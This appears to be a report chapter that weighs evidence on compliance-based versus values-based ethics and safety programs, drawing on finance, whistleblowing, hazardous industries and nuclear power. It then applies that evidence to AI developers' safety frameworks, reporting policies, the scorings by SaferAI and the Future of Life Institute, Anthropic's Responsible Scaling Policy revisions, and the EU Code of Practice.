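The Series 66, an exam that qualifies many US investment advisers, changed in 2010. According to Walsh's *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT's business school, the old exam was 80 percent rules and ethics and 20 percent technical material such as capital market theory. The new exam was split evenly between the two. Researchers could therefore compare people who had passed very similar exams that covered different amounts of ethics.

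*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) found that advisers who passed the exam that covered more rules and ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. The sample included nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives who worked in the United States between 2007 and 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, so both groups faced much the same supervisors, auditors and customers. This design accounts for differences in detection better than most. A difference in the groups' records is therefore likely to reflect a difference in conduct.

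The exam tested rules and ethics in a single section, so the overall result cannot show whether knowledge of the rules or commitment to values made the difference. To address this, the researchers looked separately at acts such as fraud and theft, which any adviser knows to be wrong. The gap between the two groups persisted for these acts, and the researchers concluded that the exam had affected what advisers regarded as acceptable, not just which rules they knew. Such a change is closer to the aim of a values-based program than to that of a compliance-based one, even though the exam was compulsory.

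The effect was strongest among advisers with little experience. Those who had already committed misconduct, or who worked at firms where it was common, often did not respond at all. The Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, where Kowaleski works, describes the exam as "priming", meaning early exposure to the material prepares people to behave well later. An AI developer could apply this by teaching new employees the reasons for its safety rules in their first weeks. The same course would probably do much less for a team that has skipped tests for years.

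Training also affected who stayed. After the public learned that Wells Fargo staff had opened accounts without customers' consent, the bank's advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave. More generally, Walsh reports that such advisers were 6.5 percent more likely to leave firms that later had major scandals. Good training may thus improve an individual's conduct without protecting the company. If the engineers who care most about testing resign when managers ignore it, fewer people who would object remain.

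### Internal reports, fines and lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies to examine whether heavy use of a company's reporting channel is a good or a bad sign. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems.

According to U4, an anti-corruption research center, the published study found that a higher volume of internal reports was associated with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives figures from a 2018 draft, whose measure of reporting system use included the number of reports, how much information employees gave, and how often managers followed up. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 3.8 percent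 fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1 percent less in total settlements, and the association was stronger over three years.

If companies received many reports mainly because they had more misconduct, they should also have faced more lawsuits. The study is therefore good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a bad sign. It is weaker evidence that reporting prevents violations, because competent managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, and the companies that used their hotlines most tended to be older and more profitable.

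An internal hotline may also affect which complaints appear in outside records. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that when a company's internal system is weak or underused, problems go unaddressed and employees take them outside. A good hotline could therefore reduce lawsuits either because managers correct misconduct early or because complaints stay inside the company. Lawsuit counts would be the same in both cases, but the second would do little to protect the public if the complaint concerned a dangerous model.

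The content of the reports matters as much as the number. JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting* notes that the largest group of reports concerned human resources. An AI developer could receive many reports, almost all of them complaints about managers' behavior, while nobody reported a skipped test. Welch also thinks that companies have underrated second-hand reports. These could be valuable when few people witness a violation, such as when an engineer hears that another team reused an old result.

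A low number of reports may also mean that the hotline does not work. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tried to contact companies' reporting lines and found disconnected phone numbers, bounced emails and web links that led to the wrong page. One person who answered did not know that the number was the company's whistleblowing line.

### Enforcement from outside, alone and combined

The largest body of research based on records concerns what governments do to companies. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies and sorted the government measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these.

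Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and its effect was not consistent across types of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element, together with other interventions. They attribute the advantage of combined measures to the variety of offenders and offenses, since a measure that stops one kind of violation may do nothing about another.

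CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department profile of the 2014 Campbell review, reports that across ten studies punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on offending by companies. This may be because companies rarely face severe punishment. The Campbell review notes that offenders are generally unlikely to be caught and that fines are often smaller than the harm, so this research provides little evidence about punishment that is both likely and heavy.

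The two reviews, by overlapping teams, differ on regulatory policy. The 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues found a consistent effect only for individuals, with results for companies pointing in both directions. The 2016 article by Schell-Busey and colleagues reports a significant effect for companies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation has low confidence in the 2016 article and high confidence in the 2014 review. The case for inspections alone is therefore rather uncertain. The 2014 review also found that weaker research designs and older studies tended to show larger effects, which suggests that the true effects are smaller than the average of all studies.

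Both reviews cover government measures and leave out companies' own ethics training and compliance programs. Unlike a regulator, an employer sees its staff every day, can dismiss them, and sets the deadlines that tempt them to break rules. The parallel between a government that combines inspections with education and a company that combines audits with training is therefore suggestive at best.

### Comparison with the surveys

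Research using records of violations supports several conclusions from the surveys. Kaptein found that having a code explains very little, and in the records neither well-developed formal programs nor advertised integrity was associated with fewer violations or lawsuits. Tyler's view that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity is consistent with the finding that inspections had better results than sanctions alone, though the evidence on inspections is mixed. The record-based research also supports his conclusion that internal motives and external incentives work best together. Short and Toffel found that companies regulated themselves most reliably when they committed to it freely and regulators watched them closely.

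The records give stronger evidence for training than the surveys do, because Kowaleski and colleagues had a comparison group and Warren and colleagues, who surveyed a bank, did not.

Other survey results have less support. Kaptein found less misconduct with each additional part of a program. The workplace-safety data do not match this finding, although the two studies measured different kinds of misconduct. Surveys attribute a large influence to managers' integrity, but in the records that influence appears mostly as better business results, not as fewer violations.

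None of these studies tested the surveys' main claim, that a values orientation does more good than a compliance orientation, because none asked employees how they saw their company's program. The nearest substitutes are the ethical climate of 80 industrial companies and the employee ratings that Guiso and colleagues used. Researchers could test the claim by measuring both orientations at several hundred companies and then tracking inspectors' findings at each for some years, adjusting for how often inspectors came. That would be practical for workplace safety or air pollution, where inspectors visit thousands of sites. It would be much harder for the safety promises of AI developers, because there are only a few such companies and each may have a serious breach only once in several years.

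## Safety research in hazardous industries

Business ethics researchers mostly study people who break rules for gain, such as an adviser who defrauds a client. Many safety failures have no such motive. Staff skip a step because they are in a hurry, because skipping it has never caused trouble, or because nobody wants to hear about a problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the US Navy lost the submarine USS Scorpion after Cold War pressure to get it back into service faster led the Navy to cut safety work from an overhaul.

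A skipped safety test at an AI developer may have more in common with that overhaul than with fraud. Researchers have studied such failures for decades at mines, hospitals, oil platforms and nuclear plants, where they can often count the accidents that follow.

### Safety compliance and safety participation

Safety researchers in hazardous industries distinguish two kinds of behavior. Safety compliance means following the safety procedures that a job requires, such as wearing protective equipment. Safety participation means largely voluntary acts such as speaking up about hazards, helping colleagues work safely and suggesting better procedures. An engineer who runs the required test for dangerous biological knowledge before a model's release shows safety compliance. If she also points out that the test misses a new way of misusing the model, she shows safety participation.

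A company can check compliance against a list, but it can hardly discipline someone for failing to think of a hazard. Participation therefore probably depends more than compliance does on what staff believe about the company.

### Climate, motivation and accidents

Safety climate is employees' shared impression of how much priority their organization really gives to safety. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, usually as a snapshot of safety culture, which is deeper and changes more slowly. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of studies from many industries. The table shows its average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

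| Factor | Safety compliance | Safety participation | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate as each employee sees it | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| Safety climate averaged over a work group | 0.40 | 0.59 | −0.39 |
| Leadership | 0.24 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Safety motivation | 0.44 | Too few studies | Too few studies |
| Safety knowledge | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Climate and leadership both correlated more strongly with participation than with compliance, as expected, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. Climate was much more strongly correlated with accidents for groups (−0.39, or about 15 percent of the variation) than for individuals (−0.14, or about 2 percent), probably in part because one person's accidents are rare and depend heavily on luck. The group figure comes from only 13 samples, with 421 groups in all.

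Same-source bias is a smaller problem here than in most surveys about ethics. For individuals, 92 percent of the outcome measures came from employees' own reports, but for groups about two-thirds came from records or outside observers. Group climate correlated at −0.42 with accidents in medical and regulatory records, but at only −0.21 with self-reported accidents. If employees' general mood had produced the link, the correlation with self-reported accidents should have been the stronger one.

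However, most of the studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, and an accident can make staff think worse of their employer's priorities. Neal and Griffin (2006) addressed this problem by surveying Australian hospital staff twice and tracking accidents over five years. Members of groups with a better climate later became more motivated to work safely, and more motivated staff later reported safer behavior. Groups whose behavior improved then had fewer accidents. This sequence fits a values-based account, though the accident analysis covered only 33 groups.

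In the three samples of work groups that Christian and colleagues could combine, safety compliance was lower where work pressure was higher (−0.38). Groups in organizations with stronger human resource practices for safety, which include training and rewards, had fewer accidents (−0.46, also from three samples). Both results support Paine's advice to examine targets and pay after a breach.

### Leadership

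Research on leadership comes closest to comparing the two kinds of program. Transformational leaders set an example, describe an appealing goal, encourage people to think for themselves, and attend to each person's needs. Active transactional leaders set clear expectations, monitor whether staff meet them, and reward or correct staff accordingly. The first style resembles a values-based program and the second a compliance-based one, although a manager can use both.

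Clarke (2013), as summarized in Mynewsdesk's *Ny metastudie*, concluded from a meta-analysis that active transactional leadership was important for safety compliance, while transformational leadership mainly encouraged participation. Combining the two looked most beneficial. *Reconciling General and Safety-Specific Transformational Leadership* (Nguyen, Turner and colleagues, 2023) reports that Clarke pooled 37 studies, and that four meta-analyses, including hers, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between constructive leadership and safety behavior.

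Later studies differ on which leadership style matters more. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee*, combined 35 samples and found that transformational leadership raised participation more than transactional leadership did. A larger meta-analysis by Zhanna Lyubykh and colleagues covered 175 articles and 104,364 employees. It found that task-oriented leadership, in which leaders make goals and duties clear, had the largest effect on climate, motivation, compliance and participation, according to Haskayne School of Business' *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022). Lyubykh's team also found signs of same-source bias and of publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results stay unpublished.

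The findings may conflict because Zhao and colleagues studied leadership aimed at safety, whereas many other studies measured leadership in general. Nguyen and colleagues cite a non-experimental comparison from 2019 in which ordinary leadership focused on safety predicted safe behavior better than general transformational leadership did. In their own two studies, inspiring leadership about safety explained more of the differences in participation than inspiring leadership in general, but employees could tell the two apart only where they saw little safety concern in their work.

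An office of software engineers is probably a low-hazard workplace, since they face little risk of serious injury there. If so, an AI developer cannot assume that a research director who inspires her team to do excellent work also makes it careful about dangerous models. She would have to ask specifically about the tests of those models.

### Training and engineering controls

*The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes* (2022), a meta-analysis of 100 samples, gives some idea of how much a company can change, which correlations do not show. It puts the effect of safety training at 0.87 standard deviations for knowledge but only 0.25 for participation. After training, the average employee would outscore about 81 percent of untrained colleagues on knowledge but only about 60 percent on participation. Safety courses are therefore best at teaching employees the rules.

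The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found that engineering controls, which physically change the work, reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when nobody had to decide to use them. Safety-climate interventions, which try to change attitudes through measures such as feedback or leadership training, had more modest effects over short follow-up periods. Combining measures at several levels of an organization had moderate to strong effects, especially when the mix included engineering controls.

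A machine guard that workers cannot remove protects them whether or not they fear punishment or have good values. At an AI developer, an automatic block on untested releases would work the same way, as would a system that made it impossible to copy model weights to an unapproved server. But these controls cannot make someone notice that a test measures the wrong thing.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators require workers both to follow strict procedures and to think for themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought the term "safety culture" into wide use after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the agency's advisory group asks every worker for a questioning attitude and a rigorous, prudent approach. Before a task, a worker with a questioning attitude considers whether she understands it, what could go wrong, and what she would do if it did. A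 rigorous, prudent approach means following the procedure, staying alert for the unexpected, and stopping to think when a problem arises.

An operator who believes a procedure is wrong should therefore stop and get it corrected, not quietly do something better. This addresses the difficulty that Regan's bankruptcy lawyer illustrates, because staff use judgment to detect that a rule has failed but do not decide alone to ignore it.

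The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed nine traits of a good safety culture in a 2011 policy statement, including a questioning attitude, sound work processes, and an environment where staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The statement is not a regulation, so a plant does not break the law by having a poor safety culture. But plants must still follow binding technical rules, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant.

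Assessments of nuclear safety culture have had some success in predicting safety performance. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared staff surveys from nearly all US plants with other safety measures. Better survey results were associated with better performance at about the same time, but the link with later performance was less certain. All the plants were heavily inspected, so the comparison cannot show what a good culture would achieve without inspection.

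The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) missed the most serious warning at an American nuclear plant in recent decades. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer and had let its operator postpone an inspection for several weeks. The operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office criticized the NRC for having no adequate way to assess safety culture, and the NRC later added such assessments to its oversight.

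The company that ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant misled its regulator, much as a manager at an AI developer might mislead an outside evaluator. On-site inspectors, detailed rules and severe penalties did not prevent this, because the inspectors relied partly on what the company told them.

### The ladder of safety cultures

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations into pathological, bureaucratic and generative types by how they handle unwelcome information. Dianne Parker, Patrick Hudson and other researchers working with the oil industry extended this into a five-step ladder. The last column applies the ladder to an invented case in which an engineer reports that her team reused an old test result.

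| Step | General attitude | Response to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Safety matters only if someone gets caught | Managers ask who else knows |
| Reactive | Safety gets attention after an accident | Managers act only if the model has caused harm |
| Calculative | Systems and paperwork manage the hazards | The compliance office logs the breach and closes it |
| Proactive | Staff look for problems before harm occurs | Managers rerun the test and check other teams |
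| Generative | Safety is part of how everyone works | The team had already raised the problem and stopped the release |

A well-run compliance-oriented program sits roughly at the calculative step of the ladder. The ladder is useful for asking concrete questions, but it puts rules and values on one scale, even though a program can be strong on both. It was based on interviews with oil company executives, not on accident records, so it does not show that companies climb in this order or that each step saves lives.

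### Objections to safety culture

Researchers do not agree on what they are measuring. Christian and colleagues criticized the field for lacking clear and consistent definitions, even of "safety performance", which can mean either behavior or accidents. Nguyen and colleagues also report correlations of about 0.85 between scales meant to measure different kinds of safety leadership, which suggests that new terms often describe the same thing.

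Another difficulty is hindsight. After an accident, investigators look for signs of a poor culture and can nearly always find some, but plants without accidents may have the same signs. The diagnosis of an accident can also change considerably. The IAEA's advisory group put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators in 1986, but in 1992 it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to what the operators had never been told. An assessment is stronger evidence if the assessors write it down before anyone knows the outcome.

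Talk of safety culture can also shift blame onto workers. Kroll and colleagues describe how factory owners and machine designers once attributed injuries to workers' misuse, and how people close to an automated system still get blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. For example, an AI developer might give an evaluator two days for a test that needs two weeks, and she might miss a dangerous ability in the model. If the company then sends her on a safety-culture course, it is blaming her attitude for a problem its schedule caused.

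The newest objection is to the idea of building a safety culture at all. In a July 2026 article, Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn engineers against treating culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Culture grows out of an organization's history, power relations and habits. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision stands only if the organization has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

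Kroll and colleagues use the 1986 Challenger launch as their main example. A few engineers warned repeatedly that launching below the temperature range the rockets were designed for raised the risk of failure. The warnings reached managers, who launched anyway. They conclude that dissent needs protected channels, standing and a real ability to affect decisions. They add that appointing an official critic does little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality.

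This argument is based largely on disasters, so it shares the hindsight problem: it does not show how often organizations with the same weaknesses avoided them. Managers can still have some effect, since climate interventions had modest effects in the review of accident prevention. The argument is useful in practice because it shifts attention from attitudes to authority. A developer can decide before a release which test results, or whose objection, will stop it, instead of debating each warning close to the launch date.

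### What carries over to AI developers

The distinction between compliance and participation applies directly to AI developers. So do automatic controls, the rule that staff stop when a procedure seems wrong, and the finding that leaders need to pay attention to safety specifically. All of these can be used without accident statistics.

The evidence that a good safety climate reduces accidents is harder to apply to AI developers. A mining company with 40 crews and 200 injuries a year can check whether crews with poor climate scores get hurt more often, and can drop survey questions that don't help predict injuries. An AI developer with 40 teams and one serious breach in several years has too few breaches to do the same. It could count smaller events, such as late tests, overridden checks and near misses, but these counts would depend on how willing staff are to report them.

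Frequent events may also be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The review panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions. An AI developer with few security lapses and punctual paperwork could similarly assume, wrongly, that its evaluations of dangerous abilities are sound.

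A miner who ignores a procedure risks his own life, so a good safety climate reinforces a motive he already has, whereas an engineer who skips a test mostly endangers strangers. The correlations from hazardous workplaces could therefore overstate what climate alone would do at an AI company.

Outside assessment could make up for some of the missing data. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to internal records and staff interviews regularly examine matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Auditors who recorded their judgments each time would gradually build up predictions that could be checked against later events.

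## What AI developers' written programs contain

Independent auditors do not yet report regularly on safety culture at AI developers, so outsiders judge these companies largely by what they publish. The main document is the safety framework, and some companies also publish a policy on how staff can report concerns. Companies usually do not publish their disciplinary procedures and training materials, although those would show most clearly what happens to an engineer who skips a test.

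### Rules in the frameworks

Frameworks consist mostly of rules. The central ones set thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, includes one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers the automation of AI research. Anthropic will treat it as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

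Anthropic's policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to keep the company to its mission, must approve the report too.

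Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development in one place and have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether people or AI systems. This is the most compliance-oriented element of the policy. It could also make it easier to deter misconduct through a high chance of detection, as in Becker's model, because a company that can have software read every log no longer has to choose a few cases to audit. Killingsworth's warning that staff take heavy monitoring as distrust would still apply, and Anthropic has not published evidence on how its employees see the plan.

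Discipline gets much less space. Anthropic promises to investigate reports of noncompliance promptly and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but it names no penalty. Most of the rules bind the company and its top executives, and the policy does not specify which acts by an engineer would count as misconduct.

### Values in the frameworks

The table sorts the main elements of five companies' frameworks. The Anthropic row describes version 3.4. The other four rows rely on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed the versions in force in 2025. Those companies have since updated their frameworks.

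| Company | Rules | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds; approval by two executives; central logs; yearly outside check of procedures | Staff comment on draft Risk Reports; at least 200 employees see the full text |
| OpenAI | A promise to halt development at "Critical" capability until safeguards exist; a board committee can reverse decisions | An internal Safety Advisory Group can challenge managers; staff can ask for summaries of test results |
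| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels; review by unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | A reference to Google's other responsibility practices |
| Meta | A promise to stop development if safeguards fail for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | A general commitment to release models responsibly |
| xAI | Thresholds; an option to shut a system down temporarily | A statement that the company "seriously considers safety and security"; possible surveys of employees; protection for staff who report breaches |

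The right-hand column is shorter and vaguer. Some of its entries are statements by leaders, which are as easy to make as the advertised values that Guiso and colleagues studied. The invitations to challenge decisions are more substantial because they give particular people something to do. At Anthropic, employees who see the unredacted report can compare it with the public version and object if the redactions hide something important. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation".

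Training in judgment is the hardest element to find. The training that Stelling and colleagues credited to Anthropic was compulsory and covered information security, which consists largely of rules. Outside the five companies, the chipmaker NVIDIA committed to regular safety drills and to interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk. Drills more closely resemble the practice on hard cases that made ethics courses more effective.

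### Scores for risk culture

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion they gave a percentage, the passage that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

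On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent, followed by Anthropic and xAI at 50 percent. Two related criteria gave a more mixed picture:

- **Tone from the top:** Anthropic and xAI scored 50 percent, and Google DeepMind and Meta 10 percent.
- **Speaking up:** Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent, xAI 75 percent and OpenAI 25 percent. OpenAI lost points because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

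Companies scored low on culture even though ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for having a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. They evidently find it easier to write down who decides than how staff should think and talk about risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because companies have not adopted practices that exist elsewhere. A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent.

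A low score may also mean that the company put the relevant text in another document. OpenAI publishes a separate policy on raising concerns, and Google DeepMind describes its framework as an addition to Google's existing practices. An employee at either company would read those other documents too, so the scores measure the frameworks better than they measure the safety programs as a whole.

### Scores for reporting policies

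The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. It organized the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, 2026. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, and five companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains they knew best from A+ to F. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

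Reporting policies fall under governance and accountability, a domain with four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure. The other three cover how openly the company describes its reporting system, how good its policy is, and whether its record suggests that staff can safely use the system.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B | C+ |
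| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

All nine companies received zero for measuring whether their reporting system works. This may be the most useful result in the index, because a company can write a good policy in a week but can learn whether staff trust it only by checking, for instance by counting reports, surveying employees and testing the hotline. Without these checks, a company would not notice a dead phone line of the kind Soltes found.

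The index has several weaknesses. The institute takes positions on the matters it grades. One information-sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These indicators affect the overall grade but do not directly affect the governance grades. The panel includes academics but also campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

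The two scoring exercises are also not independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading. When both rank Anthropic first on frameworks, the second ranking therefore adds only limited evidence to the first.

### Anthropic's reporting policy

Anthropic scored well partly because its promises are detailed. Under version 3.4 of the policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, it also goes to a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts that would keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.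 Such contracts have caused disputes at other developers.

Early in 2026, the separate policy on noncompliance added what Anthropic (2026) describes as a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. A values-oriented program would use a hotline this way. For example, an engineer who is unsure whether last month's test still counts can ask before she files it, without accusing anyone.

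Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its safety framework. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that Anthropic handles other misconduct, including breaches of the law, under policies it had not published at the time. An employee who suspects that a manager misled an evaluator would first have to work out whether this breaks the framework, the law or an internal rule. Outsiders could check the promised protection only if the case fell under the framework.

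### The pledges to pause

The biggest change to any of these documents came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0. The old policy required a matching set of safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to the original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures fall behind its models.

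Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the second group, as recommendations. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
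- Governments had moved slowly, so other developers were not under the same obligations.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organization RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

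Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That choice deserves some credit, since the alternative would have been a program that existed only on paper.

Critics answer that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders hold this view, and that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are racing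 ahead, but a pledge that applies only if they also stop has no effect then.

The old promises had more exceptions than many readers noticed. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's earlier policy at only 50 percent on halting development. That policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. xAI's 2025 framework left shutting down a system to the company's discretion, and between February and August of that year xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that without a stated reason, readers cannot tell whether such a change reflects learning or a lower standard. Anthropic did state its reasons in 2026, which makes its change easier to judge, though not necessarily better.

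### From rules to judgment

Defenders could describe version 3.0 as a move from rules toward judgment. Fixed thresholds invite the kind of literal reading that Regan described at Enron. A requirement to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks is harder to satisfy on a technicality. Anthropic now also publishes goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and reports its progress on them. One goal was to build an automated method for finding ways around its own biological weapons safeguards, meant to match everything that participants in its public bug bounty could find. Anthropic completed this in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

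A values-oriented program relies on the judgment of staff as well as executives, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies mainly on executives. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Version 3.0 also replaces a rule about outcomes with rules about disclosure. An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can no longer quote the old rule to her manager, but she can quote Anthropic's promises to publish a Risk Report, to follow the safeguards described in it or disclose the deviation, and to hear objections from staff.

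Losing the pledge could affect whether the rest of the staff see the company's safety rules as legitimate. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. Employees who joined for the pledge may take its removal as a sign that other safety rules will also yield under pressure, or they may respect leaders for admitting that they could not keep it. Nobody has published survey data showing which reaction was more common.

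Events since then show that developers can use their discretion to be cautious. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, although no security incident had occurred. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. Anthropic had clarified in the policy in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

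This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a real competitive disadvantage for safety, since six weeks is a long time when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the account comes from the chief executive, in an essay that also argues for legislation. The delay came within weeks of Anthropic's stock market debut, and Guiso and colleagues found that publicly traded companies scored lower on integrity than similar private ones. A later chief executive could skip such a delay under the new rule without first changing the policy, as the old rule would have required.

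Anthropic also seems to see some value in fixed rules. Amodei announced a new one under which, for a trial period, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. A waiting period is easy for staff to understand and for an auditor to check.

### The European Code of Practice

European and American laws now refer to these documents. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on such models.

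Measure 8.3 of the Code commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for systemic risk take a reasoned and balanced approach to it. It gives these examples of signs:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework clearly to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. The staff who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge it without bias and discourage excessive risk-taking.
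4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
6. The company tells staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

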